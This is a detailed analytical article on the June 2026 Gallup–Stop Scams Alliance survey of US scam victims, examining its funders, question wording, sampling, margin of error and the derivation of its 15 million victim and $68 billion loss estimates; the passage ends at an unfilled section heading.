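# The Gallup–Stop Scams Alliance survey of June 2026 on scams, AI and deepfakes in the United States

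## What the survey is and who produced it

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) is a report on how many American adults lost money to scams in 2025, how much they lost and how the loss affected their finances and mental health. Gallup, the polling company, surveyed 5,173 adults between 8 January and 18 February 2026. The Stop Scams Alliance, a nonprofit that campaigns against consumer fraud, commissioned the survey, and a group of banks, technology companies, telephone companies and foundations paid for it.

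The three headline figures come from two different groups of respondents. Gallup projected that about 15 million adults fell for a scam in 2025 from the 6% of all respondents who said they had personally been a victim. It projected these victims' total losses, about $68 billion, from the average loss they reported. The finding that 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake comes from a wider group of 472 respondents, who described a scam that affected either them or someone they live with. Multiplying $68 billion by 12% does not give an estimate of what Americans lost to AI scams, because the groups differ and because victims may lose more or less to AI scams than to other scams.

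A deepfake is audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular person. A scammer might use it to imitate a grandchild phoning to ask for bail money. "AI" is a broader term than either, since scammers can also use chatbots to write their messages.

### What counts as a scam

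Gallup asked respondents to think of a scam as happening "when someone is deceived into losing money". Identity theft, fraudulent credit card charges and card skimming (copying a card with a hidden reader) count only if somebody personally tricked the victim. Under this definition, a caller who poses as the bank and talks a cardholder into reading out the card number has committed a scam, but a thief who buys a stolen number and shops with it has not. One of the 20 people Gallup interviewed at length was targeted by a scam after she posted online that two of her cats were missing. A caller who claimed to be from the sheriff's department passed her on to a supposed emergency vet, who wanted more than $780 for surgery.

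The survey's question about 2025 was slightly broader than the definition because it also covered "providing access to a financial account". Gallup then excluded from its count respondents who reported a scam but no loss of money.

The totals depend heavily on what counts as a scam. In the same survey, 6% of adults said they had experienced identity theft in 2025, about the same share as fell for a scam. Counting all identity theft could have nearly doubled the number of victims, depending on how many people experienced both. A broader definition may also have raised the total in a February 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, which asked adults whether they had ever given away money *or personal information* to a scammer. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports that about 3 in 10 said yes. Gallup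 asked only about losing money and got 24%. The two polls differ in other ways too, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

### Who commissioned it, and when it came out

Ken Westbrook founded and runs the Stop Scams Alliance. He spent 33 years in US intelligence, at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and later held senior posts at two large software firms, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ken Westbrook*. His organisation wants to stop scams before they reach consumers by blocking spoofed calls, fake texts and malicious advertisements, and it puts less emphasis on teaching people to be careful or pursuing criminals afterwards. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) calls this approach "left of boom", a military phrase for the time before a bomb goes off. The Alliance also wants a national strategy against scams and a hub where companies and government would share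 data on them.

Westbrook's stated reason for commissioning the survey, given in the announcement of 10 December 2025, was that "good policy requires good data". One of the funders reposted the announcement (Somos' *Gallup and Stop Scams Alliance to Explore the Scope and Impact* (2025)). But the Alliance is an advocacy group, and it had already decided how large the problem was before Gallup interviewed anyone. The first goal listed in Stop Scams Alliance's *About Us* is to document the extent of consumer fraud and to raise awareness of "the extent of the crisis". In 2025 the Alliance warned on its home page that AI was "about to make things much worse".

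The new figures were lower than the ones the Alliance had been using. Its home page gave 21 million victims a year, from a Gallup poll of October 2023, and annual losses of $158 billion, from a Federal Trade Commission estimate adjusted for unreported fraud. The survey it sponsored gave 15 million victims and $68 billion. Differences in method may account for much of the drop, and the drop does not show that scams declined. Still, a sponsor that wanted the largest possible numbers would have had little reason to publish these.

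(Gallup and the Alliance do not quite agree on their own history. Gallup's *Scams in the United States*, the web page that introduces the report, calls it their "first joint study". The Alliance's annual report describes the 2023 poll as a partnership with Gallup as well.)

The first results, announced for spring 2026, came out in June. Gallup and the Alliance gave figures exclusively to the Associated Press, which published Thomson-DeVeaux's story on 25 June. Her article included the 6% of adults who fell for a scam themselves and the roughly 1 in 10 whose household was hit, but not the estimated $68 billion in losses or anything about AI. The full report followed on 30 June with a Gallup press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), which also left out the AI figure. Ash (2026) summarised the results for Gallup's news site at about the same time, in *Scam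 Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*.

### The funders

Gallup names twelve funders:

- JPMorganChase, Navy Federal Credit Union and the American Bankers Association Foundation, from banking
- the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, which belongs to the body that oversees US stockbrokers
- Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Match Group, which owns Tinder and other dating services
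- AT&T, the telephone company, and Somos, which manages telephone number data
- Feedzai and Netcraft, which sell protection against fraud
- Checkr.org, the charitable arm of a background-check company
- the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry association that works against spam and other abuse of messaging networks

The opening page includes the sentence "The insights expressed in this report are those of Gallup" and the usual disclaimer that they are not necessarily the funders' views.

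Several of these companies have a stake in the answers. Scammers find and talk to victims on some of the companies' services, and the banks move the money. Thomson-DeVeaux reported that in the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 of the people whom scammers had contacted named Facebook or its Messenger as a channel for at least one attempt, while about 2 in 10 named WhatsApp and about 2 in 10 named Instagram. A bigger scam problem also means a bigger market for what Feedzai and Netcraft sell. A bank, a phone company and a social network would each welcome a survey that placed the problem with one of the others, but the fact that they all paid for the same survey probably restrains each of them a little.

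The questionnaire is the more concrete route for influence. In June 2025 M3AAWG held a session called "Designing a Nationwide Scam Survey: What Should We Ask?" at its Vancouver meeting, and Westbrook credited attendees with helping to create the first draft of the questions. Members sent further comments afterwards. While Gallup was still collecting answers, M3AAWG wrote that "several" of its members had helped design the survey. By release day, in M3AAWG's *With Scams in America Spiraling, Research Confirms the Urgent Need*, this had become "many of our members designed its underlying survey questions". Their involvement may well have improved the survey, because people who fight scams for a living know which questions are worth asking, but it also means that the independence Gallup claims for its insights does not extend to the choice of questions.

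None of this is evidence that a funder changed a number. Gallup also published the wording of the questions behind the victim count and the loss total, and the arithmetic for the $68 billion, so readers can check those two figures themselves.

### Why a survey, when complaint data already existed

Two federal bodies publish the best-known totals of reported fraud losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, runs the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database of fraud complaints from the public, other agencies and private organisations. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports only of internet crime. The two overlap, as AARP, the association for older Americans, points out, but the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly. The FTC counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, the highest total on record.

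Neither body can turn its complaints into a national total of scams. In *Consumer Protection*, Bagdoyan (2026) explained why to a congressional committee in March 2026 on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The agencies have no common definition of a scam, and IC3's complaint form has no set field for marking a complaint as scam-related. The FBI had to compile a figure for scams alone specially for the auditors, and arrived at roughly 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion in losses for 2023. A third agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, does not require people who complain to state how much they lost.

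Most victims never complain to the government. One could correct for that by dividing the number of complaints by the share of victims who file one, but nobody knows that share well. Bagdoyan cited a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement, and a study in which about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau (a private group that handles complaints about businesses). Each complaint would represent between six and seven victims at the 15% rate and about twenty at the 5% rate. The two rates measure somewhat different things, but using the lower one instead of the higher one triples the estimated national total.

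Even a correct overall reporting rate would not be enough to estimate total losses, because people report large losses more often than small ones. Gallup found that 3% of household scams under $125 were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Expensive cases are therefore overrepresented in the complaints, and multiplying all reported losses by the same factor would overstate the total.

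A survey can count scam victims who told no one, because it asks a cross-section of the public. According to the Alliance's annual report, the last federal survey on fraud dated from 2017, and the Alliance had persuaded the Census Bureau to carry out a new one. The auditors wanted the FTC, the FBI and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to produce a single estimate of how many people scams affect. The FBI disagreed, and the FTC took no position.

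### How to read a survey figure

Researchers can draw conclusions about some 267 million adults from 5,173 respondents only if they select the respondents at random. If people could volunteer, scam victims might be overrepresented because they have a story to tell. Gallup drew its respondents from the Gallup Panel, a standing group that it recruits mostly by dialling random telephone numbers. Pew Research Center (2025), which recruits a similar panel through random home addresses, says the advantage of this approach is that nearly all US adults have a chance of being selected.

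Some kinds of people are more likely than others to agree to answer when Gallup selects them. Weighting corrects for this by counting some respondents more than others. If young adults make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, each of them counts double. Gallup weighted its sample to match the population by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity and education. It could not weight by traits such as wariness of strangers, which may affect both whether people fall for scams and whether they answer pollsters.

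The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who is sampled. At the usual 95% level, about 95 out of 100 surveys run in the same way would produce a range that contains the true figure. Gallup gives ±1.6 percentage points for the whole sample and ±5.2 for the 472 people who described a household scam. The Associated Press printed ±1.4 for the whole sample, which is what the standard formula gives for 5,173 people without the extra uncertainty from weighting. The margin covers only chance, not errors such as respondents misremembering the year of a scam or not realising that a voice was cloned. A larger sample would not reduce those errors.

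The median loss is the middle value when all the losses are ranked by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five victims lost $100, $200, $500, $1,000 and $50,000, their median loss would be $500 and their mean loss would be $10,360, almost all of it due to one person. The real losses are similarly lopsided. Across all the household scams that people described to Gallup, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. The median better reflects a typical loss, but a national total requires multiplying the mean by the number of victims. The $68 billion therefore depends heavily on a few very large losses.

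## How 15 million victims were estimated

Gallup estimated that there were 15 million victims by multiplying the 5.8% of its 5,173 respondents who had personally lost money to a scam in 2025 by the roughly 267 million adults in the United States. The population figure comes from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey, and is not in serious doubt. The 5.8% depends on who answered, what Gallup asked them and how accurately they replied.

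### Recruitment and response

The Gallup Panel dates from 2004, according to Gallup (2022), and has about 100,000 members, some of them recruited through random addresses instead of telephone numbers. Gallup can reach about 80,000 of them by email and the rest by post. For the scam survey, members with an email address answered online between 9 and 22 January 2026, and those without one answered on paper between 8 January and 18 February.

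The paper version of the survey probably matters more for this subject than for most. People who don't use email aren't exposed to phishing messages or most fake web shops, but they still have telephones, so a web-only survey could have overestimated or underestimated the scam rate.

Most people a pollster approaches never answer the survey. In the February poll by the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC, 2026), about 25% of the households NORC approached joined its panel, and about 26% of the members invited to the poll completed it, for an overall response rate of 6.6%. Gallup's methodology gives no response rate, but Gallup recruits its panel in a similar way, so its rate is probably low too. A low rate doesn't bias the estimate if the people who answer fall for scams as often as the people who don't. Nobody can check whether they do, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Trusting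 people may be more likely both to join a panel and to believe a scammer, which would make it too high, while people who recently lost money to a scammer may ignore an unexpected questionnaire, which would make it too low.

### The six questions

Gallup published the wording of six questions, with a warning that they are excerpts and not in the exact order of the full survey. Respondents first read the definition of a scam and a promise that their answers would stay confidential. The questions then ran as follows:

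1. Has a scammer ever deceived a family member outside your household into losing money? (44% of adults said yes.)
2. Has this ever happened to someone within your household?
3. Has it ever happened to you in your adult life, and if so, how many times? (24% said it had, including 10% who said it had happened more than once.)
4. Between 1 January and 31 December 2025, did a scammer deceive you or another member of your household into losing money "or providing access to a financial account"?
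5. Who was deceived: "Myself" or "Another person in my household"?
6. How much money did the scam take, including anything the victim later got back?

Gallup excluded cases in which no one lost money. Someone who gave a caller their bank account password but changed it before any money was taken could therefore correctly answer yes to the fourth question but would not be counted.

After this exclusion, 10% of adults remained. About 6% of adults had answered "Myself" to the fifth question, and 4% had named another person. Gallup used only the 6% for its national total because a household with two adults has two chances of being sampled. If both adults' answers counted, a scam against either of them would be counted twice as often as it should be.

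The fifth question can miss some victims because, just before it, Gallup told respondents from households with more than one scam in 2025 to think only of the most costly one. Suppose a woman lost $100 to a fake web shop and her husband lost $5,000 to a fake investment adviser. If Gallup surveyed her, she would correctly answer "Another person in my household" and would not be counted as a victim. Ash describes the 4% as adults who "themselves were not scammed", but Gallup's published questions do not establish that. If one in ten of them had also lost money personally, the count would be about a million people too low.

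Respondents also seem to have missed some scams against the people they live with. In a home with two adults, Gallup is equally likely to pick either one, so if both know about every scam, "Another person" should be as common an answer as "Myself". Adults who live alone can only answer "Myself", which explains some of the difference between 6% for "Myself" and 4% for "Another person", but households with three or more adults have the opposite effect. The most likely reason for the rest is that some victims don't tell the people they live with, a possibility Gallup also notes.

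### Weighting and the margin of error

Of the 5,173 people in the sample, 472 (9.1%) reported a household scam. Weighting raised the estimate to 10% of adults because groups that reported more scams, such as people without a university degree, were underrepresented in the sample.

Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise. If half the respondents counted four and a half times as much as the other half, for example, the result would depend mostly on the heavier half, and the sample would be only as precise as a smaller unweighted one. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. Gallup puts it at 1.4, about the same as in this example. Dividing 5,173 by 1.4 gives roughly 3,700, so the survey is about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 3,700 people.

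The usual formula for the margin of error at the 95% level, with the design effect included, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(design effect × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the share who gave a particular answer. With n = 5,173, p = 0.5 and a design effect of 1.4, the margin is 1.6 percentage points, as Gallup reports. Pollsters quote the margin for a 50% answer because it is widest there. For the share of personal victims, p = 0.058, the margin is 0.75 points. The true share is therefore between about 5.05% and 6.55%, or 13.5 to 17.5 million people, if random sampling is the only source of error.

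### 15.1 million or 15.5 million

Gallup's estimate of 15.1 million victims is slightly lower than the figures in its methodology imply. The methodology gives the share of adults who were victims as 5.8% and the adult population as 267,241,508, which multiply to 15,500,007. The report does not explain the difference.

Rounding can't explain the 15.1 million figure, because the lowest share that rounds to 5.8% is 5.75%, which would still give 15.4 million. To reach 15.1 million, Gallup would have needed a share of about 5.65% or a population of about 260 million. Somebody may have calculated the figure from an earlier version of the data and not updated it, but that is a guess. The $68 billion loss estimate fits 15.5 million victims, not 15.1 million.

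The gap of 400,000 people matters little because the margin of error is about two million in each direction. It does affect the headline, though, because 15,500,007 would round to 16 million.

### Errors that the margin does not cover

People misdate events, so someone who filled in the mail survey in February 2026 might have dated a scam to 2025 when it happened in November 2024 or only three weeks before they responded. Gallup reduced this risk by naming exact dates and surveying people soon after the year ended. Asking about lifetime scams may also have helped, since people could report older scams in answer to that question.

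The lifetime and one-year figures are hard to reconcile. If 5.8% of adults fell for a scam each year, and previous victims were no more likely than others to fall for another, about 26% would fall for at least one within five years. Yet only 24% said they had ever fallen for one as adults. Scams may have become much more common recently, and some people fall for them repeatedly. But respondents may also have forgotten older scams or misdated some of them to 2025. The survey offers no way to tell how much each factor contributes.

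Shame lowers the count because some people will not admit to a loss even on a confidential form. Gallup mentions in its press release that the victims it interviewed at length often spoke of shame and self-blame. Admitting a loss on paper or a screen is probably easier than telling an interviewer, but there is little evidence of this for fraud. *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023) compared ten fraud surveys and found no clear relationship between the interview method and the share of respondents counted as victims.

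Other victims never realise they are victims. Somebody who gives $50 to a bogus disaster appeal may go on thinking it helped. Some people know what happened but don't consider it fraud. The 2017 fraud survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, avoided the word "fraud" in its opening questions and asked about it only later. Figures in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan 2021) imply that 23% of the people who met the bureau's definition did not think they had experienced fraud. Gallup used the words "scam" and "scammer" from the start, so it may have missed people like these.

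False "yes" answers push the count up. Before the 2017 survey, researchers at RTI International, a research institute, tested the bureau's questions in about 300 online and 40 in-person interviews. Langton and colleagues report that in the early rounds, many people said yes because of legitimate investments that had lost money, fast food that did not look like its picture, or loans that relatives had spent on something else. The researchers rewrote the questions until such answers became less common.

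Gallup partly guarded against this by showing respondents its definition first and asking how much money they had lost to the scam. But its methodology describes no comparable testing, and some cases are hard for anybody to classify. The Associated Press interviewed Towonna Harris, who ordered goods that never came, for a story that Claims Journal reprinted as *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). She thought the company was legitimate until she saw reviews that called it a scam. A customer in her position can't easily tell a fraudulent shop from a badly run one.

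Careless answers are another source of error. NORC discarded 93 interviews from its February poll because respondents had rushed, skipped at least half the questions or given the same answer to every item in the grids. Each respondent in Gallup's survey represents about 52,000 adults on average, so 20 people wrongly reporting that they had been scammed would add about a million victims to the estimate.

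False "yes" answers matter a lot here because most people are not victims. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 fell for a scam. If one in five of them hides it or has forgotten, 40 say yes. If 2% of the other 950 also say yes by mistake, that adds 19 people. The survey then finds 59 victims, or 5.9%, although the true rate is 5%, and almost a third of those counted were not victims. If the group had 500 real victims, the same error rates would add only 10 false victims to 400 true ones.

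The same arithmetic can run backwards, from Gallup's 5.8% to the true number of victims. The error rates in this table are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones:

| Real victims who do not say so | No false "yes" answers | 1% of non-victims say yes | 2% of non-victims say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 million | 13.0 million | 10.4 million |
| 1 in 5 | 19.4 million | 16.2 million | 13.0 million |
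| 2 in 5 | 25.8 million | 21.7 million | 17.5 million |

Modest errors can change the total by more than the full margin of error. They can also cancel out, as they nearly do in the middle of the table. Gallup argues that its lifetime figures are probably too low, because victims may keep scams from their families. That is reasonable for the 44% who reported a scam against a relative living elsewhere, but it is less clear whether the figures for respondents' own scams are too low or too high.

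### What other surveys found

Other surveys that cover a single year have produced figures from about 1% to 33%. The 2017 federal survey gave the lowest figure, and Pew Research Center and Aspen Institute (2025), a policy organisation that has studied fraud and scams, gave the highest. Figures closer to the new one come from an earlier Gallup poll, *Scams* (2023); the Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), a chapter of its report on household finances; and *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA). Security Magazine's *40 Million U.S. Adults Were Victims of Fraud in 2017* reports the results of a separate FTC survey covering 2017.

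| Source | What counted | Year covered | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan | Seven kinds of fraud in which the victim paid and did not get the money back | 2017 | 1.25% |
| Gallup | Losing money through a scammer's deception | 2025 | 5.8% |
| Gallup | Sending money, or giving access to an account, because of a scammer's trick | 2022–23 | 8% |
| Federal Reserve | Financial fraud other than credit card fraud | 2025 | 8% |
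| GASA | Losing money or data to a scam | 2025–26 | 9% |
| Security Magazine (FTC survey) | Consumer fraud, including unauthorised billing | 2017 | 15.9% |
| Pew Research Center | Any of six scams or online attacks, including fraudulent card charges | 2024–25 | 32% |
| Aspen Institute | Fraud and scams | 2024 | 33% |

The largest disagreement is between two federal surveys for 2017. The FTC's figure is almost 13 times the Bureau of Justice Statistics', a difference of about 37 million people. The bureau had expected to find about 12%, according to Langton and colleagues, and it asked RTI to work out why its figure was so much lower.

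The estimates differ partly because of how strictly each agency defined fraud. In an earlier FTC survey, people counted as victims if they had paid for a business opportunity and earned less than half of what they had been led to expect. Some of them may have run a business that did badly. The bureau counted people only if somebody had tricked or lied to them and they had not got all their money back. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because even the bureau's loosest one gives only 1.6%. The FTC asked about many specific frauds, which may have helped people remember. The bureau asked a few broad questions at the end of a long-established survey about crime, where respondents may not have thought to mention a bad purchase. Langton and colleagues could not determine whether the bureau had missed victims or the other surveys had counted too many.

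Gallup's 5.8% falls between the two. Like the bureau, Gallup asked a broad question, but it let respondents decide what a scammer is and counted money that victims later recovered.

In the Federal Reserve's survey, 8% of adults experienced fraud not involving a credit card, and 65% of them lost money, which comes to about 5.2% of all adults. This is close to Gallup's figure, but partly by chance, because the two surveys counted different losses. The Federal Reserve's figure includes thefts from debit cards in which nobody deceived the cardholder, which Gallup left out. It omits scams that victims paid for by credit card, which Gallup included. The first difference raises the Federal Reserve's figure relative to Gallup's and the second lowers it, but neither survey shows by how much.

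The fall from 8% in Gallup's 2023 poll to 6% in the new survey is hard to interpret. The 2023 poll had only 1,009 respondents, so its 8% has a margin of error of about two points, and chance could just about explain the whole drop. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall in household victims from 15% to 10%, but Gallup also changed its method. In 2023 it interviewed people by telephone, asked about "the last twelve months", and counted people who had given a scammer access to an account even if they lost no money (Gallup, 2023). These changes could account for much of the decline, and a real fall in scams could account for some of it.

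The two surveys most comparable to Gallup's on lifetime losses both found 17%. AP-NORC asked separately about money and personal information, and found that 17% of adults had at some time given a scammer money and 24% had given personal information. The poll's often-quoted "3 in 10" therefore includes many people who lost no money, and the 17% who did is well below Gallup's lifetime figure of 24%. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), 17% of adults had lost money to a digital scam or cyberattack. This group included the 10% of all adults who lost it for good and the 7% who recovered it through their method of payment. The median loss was $235, less than half the median in Gallup's survey of 2025 scams.

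Both surveys drew their respondents from NORC's AmeriSpeak panel, so anything unusual about that panel would affect both, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The difference from Gallup's 24% is too large to be chance, and the wording probably explains some of it. AP-NORC asked only about scams by text message, phone call, email, online message or online advertisement, and Consumer Reports asked about digital scams. Gallup set no such limit, so its question also covered cases like that of one interviewee who lost money to a fake "secret shopper" job offer sent by post. Gallup also asked whether relatives had been scammed. If those questions came first, as they do in its published list, they may have reminded people of scams they had experienced themselves.

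### Who the victims were

Ash reports that 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree fell for a scam in 2025, compared with 4% of those with one. The rate was 9% among Hispanic adults, 8% among Black adults and 5% among White adults. It was also higher in lower-income households. These differences are statistically significant, but Gallup acknowledges in a note that they are of little use for predicting who will be a victim. Knowing that someone has no degree raises the estimated chance only from about 6% to 7%, and 91% of Hispanic adults reported no personal loss to a scam that year.

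Other surveys show part of this pattern, even where their overall rates differ widely. In Gallup's 2023 poll, 12% of adults in households earning under $50,000 had fallen for a scam, compared with 6% of those in the highest income group. The Federal Reserve found a smaller gap for fraud not involving credit cards, which affected 10% of adults with family incomes under $50,000 and 7% of those with $100,000 or more. In the 2017 federal survey, Morgan found a higher rate among Black adults (1.67%) than among White adults (1.19%), but the rate among Hispanic adults (1.15%) was about the same as among White adults. The poorest households in that survey had the highest rate, but households earning $100,000 to $199,999 had a higher rate than those earning $50,000 to $99,999.

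Gallup found no difference by age, contrary to the common idea that scams mostly catch older people. One woman in her fifties who lost money to a fake job offer told Gallup she had always thought it was "the older people that got scammed". The 2017 federal survey found no significant age difference either.

The Federal Reserve found that fraud not involving credit cards was about equally common at all ages, between 7% and 9%, while credit card fraud rose from 9% of adults under 30 to 22% of those aged 60 and over. A survey that counts stolen card numbers as scams will therefore tend to find more older victims, which may explain some of the confusion about victims' ages. Gallup's definition excludes most of those cases.

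## How the $68 billion loss was calculated

Gallup's estimate of total losses is the product of three numbers:

total loss = share of adults who were victims × number of adults × mean loss per victim

If 5.8% of the 267,241,508 adults were victims, there were about 15.5 million victims. At a mean loss of $4,371, their total loss was $67.75 billion, which Gallup rounds to $68 billion. Ash also expresses it as $186 million a day.

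Sampling error could move the estimated share of victims by about 13% in either direction, but it could make the mean loss of $4,371 wrong by half or more. Most of the uncertainty in the $68 billion total therefore comes from the mean loss.

### Which mean Gallup used

Gallup calculated the $4,371 average only from respondents who had lost money themselves. The better-known average, $5,578, covers all the household scams that respondents described. The two are easy to mix up. Feedzai (2026), one of the survey's funders, lists 15.1 million victims, $68 billion in losses and an average loss of $5,578 together, but 15.1 million times $5,578 is $84 billion.

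The lower mean is the right one because the 15.5 million people counted fell for a scam themselves, and the average should cover only their losses, not those of people they live with. Using the higher mean of $5,578 would have added about $19 billion to the total.

The two means imply that scams against other members of the household cost about $7,300 on average. Chance could explain why this is so much higher than $4,371, but people also probably don't hear about smaller losses by those they live with. A husband may never mention the $40 he spent on shoes that didn't arrive, but emptied savings are hard to hide. Some of the money may not have belonged to the household. One woman told Gallup that her father, who was running a payroll, had redirected an employee's pay after a fake email. Respondents may also have to guess how much somebody else lost, which is another reason to leave these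 cases out.

### A few large losses make up most of the total

Gallup publishes the spread of losses only for household scams as a group. The median loss was $500, and 56% of losses were $500 or less. These smaller losses account for at most $280 (56% of $500) of the $5,578 mean, or 5% of the money lost.

Gallup also says that half of victims lost between $125 and $2,000, so presumably a quarter lost less and a quarter lost more. If so, the top quarter lost at least about 90% of the money, and their losses averaged at least $20,000.

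Personal victims' losses may be spread in much the same way. If so, counting only the first $2,000 of each loss would reduce the national total from $68 billion to between $10 billion and $17 billion. The remaining $50 billion or more would be based on the answers of only about 70 respondents who reported losing more than $2,000.

Those 70 people are a quarter of the personal victims in the sample, who probably numbered about 280. Gallup doesn't publish the count, but 472 people described a household scam and a little under 60% of them, after weighting, were themselves the victims. Each of the 280 would represent about 55,000 adults, slightly more than the average respondent, because Gallup gave more weight to groups in which scams were more common.

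Every dollar a personal victim reported therefore adds about $55,000 to the national total. One of Gallup's interviewees sent $60 to a scammer who had taken over a friend's social media account, and a loss of that size adds about $3 million. A single reported loss of $200,000 adds about $11 billion, a sixth of the total.

Losses reported to the FTC are even more concentrated in a few large cases. Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) reports that losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older adults' loss reports in 2025 but 70% of the money. Their median loss was about $900. The FTC (2025) attributed much of the rise in older people's reported losses since 2020 to losses above $100,000.

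Losses over $100,000 must be rarer among Gallup's victims, because if 6% of them had lost that much, their mean loss would have been above $6,000. Some difference is expected, because people report large losses more often than small ones.

Even so, rare losses of this size are a serious problem for a survey. The FTC received 6,769 reports of six-figure losses from older people in 2025, but that count is incomplete because only about 46% of fraud reports gave an age, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). Suppose that 100,000 adults of all ages lost more than $100,000 each, including those who told nobody. A sample of 5,173 people would contain two of them on average, but it could easily contain none, or four. Each one would add at least $5.5 billion to the estimate, so a sample with four would give an estimate at least $22 billion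 higher than a sample with none, even if everybody answered accurately.

### The range around the estimate

The margin-of-error formula in the previous section works for percentages, where each respondent counts as a yes or a no. It is less suitable for a mean that depends on a few very large values. Gallup instead used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the survey's own answers.

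The five victims in the earlier example lost $100, $200, $500, $1,000 and $50,000, a mean of $10,360.

1. Draw one of the five losses at random, note it and put it back.
2. Repeat until there are five losses in the new sample. Some of the original losses will usually appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the mean of the new sample.
4. Do all this thousands of times and put the means in order.
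5. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Three of the new samples might look like this:

| Losses drawn | Mean |
|---|---|
| $100, $200, $500, $500, $1,000 | $460 |
| $100, $200, $200, $1,000, $50,000 | $10,300 |
| $100, $500, $1,000, $50,000, $50,000 | $20,320 |

The average of each new sample depends almost entirely on how many times the sample includes the $50,000 loss. About a third of the new samples omit it, and about a quarter include it at least twice. The 95% interval is therefore wide, from about $220 to about $30,200, which suggests that five such losses can establish little about the average.

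From about 280 reported losses, Gallup calculated a 95% interval of $2,055 to $7,725 for the mean loss among personal victims, and $33 billion to $114 billion for the total loss. The interval for the total extends further above the $68 billion estimate than below it, as expected when a few large losses account for much of the total.

These two intervals don't quite match. Multiplying the first by 15.5 million victims gives about $32 billion to $120 billion, which is wider than the published range. Allowing for uncertainty in the number of victims should have made the published range slightly wider than this. No single number of victims explains the difference, because the published lower end implies about 16 million and the upper end implies fewer than 15 million. Gallup may have run a separate bootstrap for the total, but it doesn't say so. The discrepancy is small compared with the width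 of the range.

The estimate of the typical loss is much more precise than the estimate of the total. For household scams, the median loss was $500, with an interval of $350 to $500, and the mean loss was $5,578, with an interval of $2,487 to $10,072.

Judging by the width of that last interval, at least one respondent probably reported a loss of more than $100,000. Gallup doesn't publish the largest answers and says only that the more costly scams "reached into the tens of thousands of dollars". But if no loss had exceeded $100,000, the interval could hardly have been wider than about $3,200 to $8,000, even if every loss had been either close to zero or exactly $100,000. This rough calculation allows for the usual effect of weighting, though it might not hold if some of the largest losses carried unusually heavy weights.

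A bootstrap draws its new samples only from the answers the survey collected. If nobody in the survey lost a million dollars, none of the new samples will contain a million-dollar loss. For losses as uneven as these, the true total could lie above the interval more often than the 95% confidence level implies. The method also treats every answer as correct, so if someone typed an extra zero, many of the new samples will include the inflated loss.

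### Whether the total is "at least $68 billion"

Gallup writes in the body of the report that losses "totaled at least $68 billion", but uses "roughly" in the methodology and "approximately" in its press release. "At least" is a much stronger claim because it makes the estimate a minimum.

Gallup argues that the survey left out some losses. Respondents described only the most costly scam in their household, so a victim's second scam of the year is missing. If one victim in ten had a second scam that cost half as much as the first, including those would add about $3.4 billion. The survey also left out scams against children and teenagers, who usually have less money to lose, and scams that respondents had forgotten or didn't want to report.

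Forgotten scams probably affect the estimate of total losses less than the estimate of the number of victims, because people are most likely to forget small losses. If Gallup had missed as many losses of $500 or less as it found, including them would raise the number of victims by more than half, but the total loss by no more than about $4 billion. Concealed scams could affect the total more, because people may be most ashamed of the largest losses. If one victim in the sample had hidden a loss of $200,000, that would have lowered the estimate by $11 billion.

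Other errors make the estimate too high. One is that the reported losses include money that victims later recovered. Victims recovered nothing in 66% of household scams, so they may have recovered something in about a third. If those victims had lost average amounts and recovered everything, the net loss would be about $45 billion. The true net figure could be higher, because some of them recovered only part of the money, or lower, if the largest losses were recovered. Including recovered money makes sense in a measure of how much scammers took, since a bank or a shop may have paid the refund, but it overstates how much poorer the victims ended up.

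Victims of fake investments may also report money they never had. Someone who pays $5,000 into a fraudulent trading site may see the displayed balance rise to $80,000 and think of the loss as $80,000. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance changed its own survey method in 2026 partly because respondents confused promised profits with actual losses, according to its *Measuring What Matters*. Gallup asked for "all money lost" and did not tell respondents to exclude such profits, although 19% of the household scams involved an investment opportunity.

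Simple mistakes can distort the estimate just as much. A victim who lost $500.00 and left out the decimal point would have reported $50,000 and added $2.7 billion to the national total. A person who counted a $40,000 loss on a legitimate investment as a scam would have added $2.2 billion.

Nobody has measured most of these errors, so their net effect is unknown. The omissions alone can't justify "at least", which would also require that victims didn't overstate their losses and that the sample didn't happen to include too many people with large ones. Gallup's own interval allows for a true figure of $33 billion from chance alone. A better description would be "about $68 billion, and quite possibly half or nearly twice that".

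### Why errors in loss surveys may not cancel out

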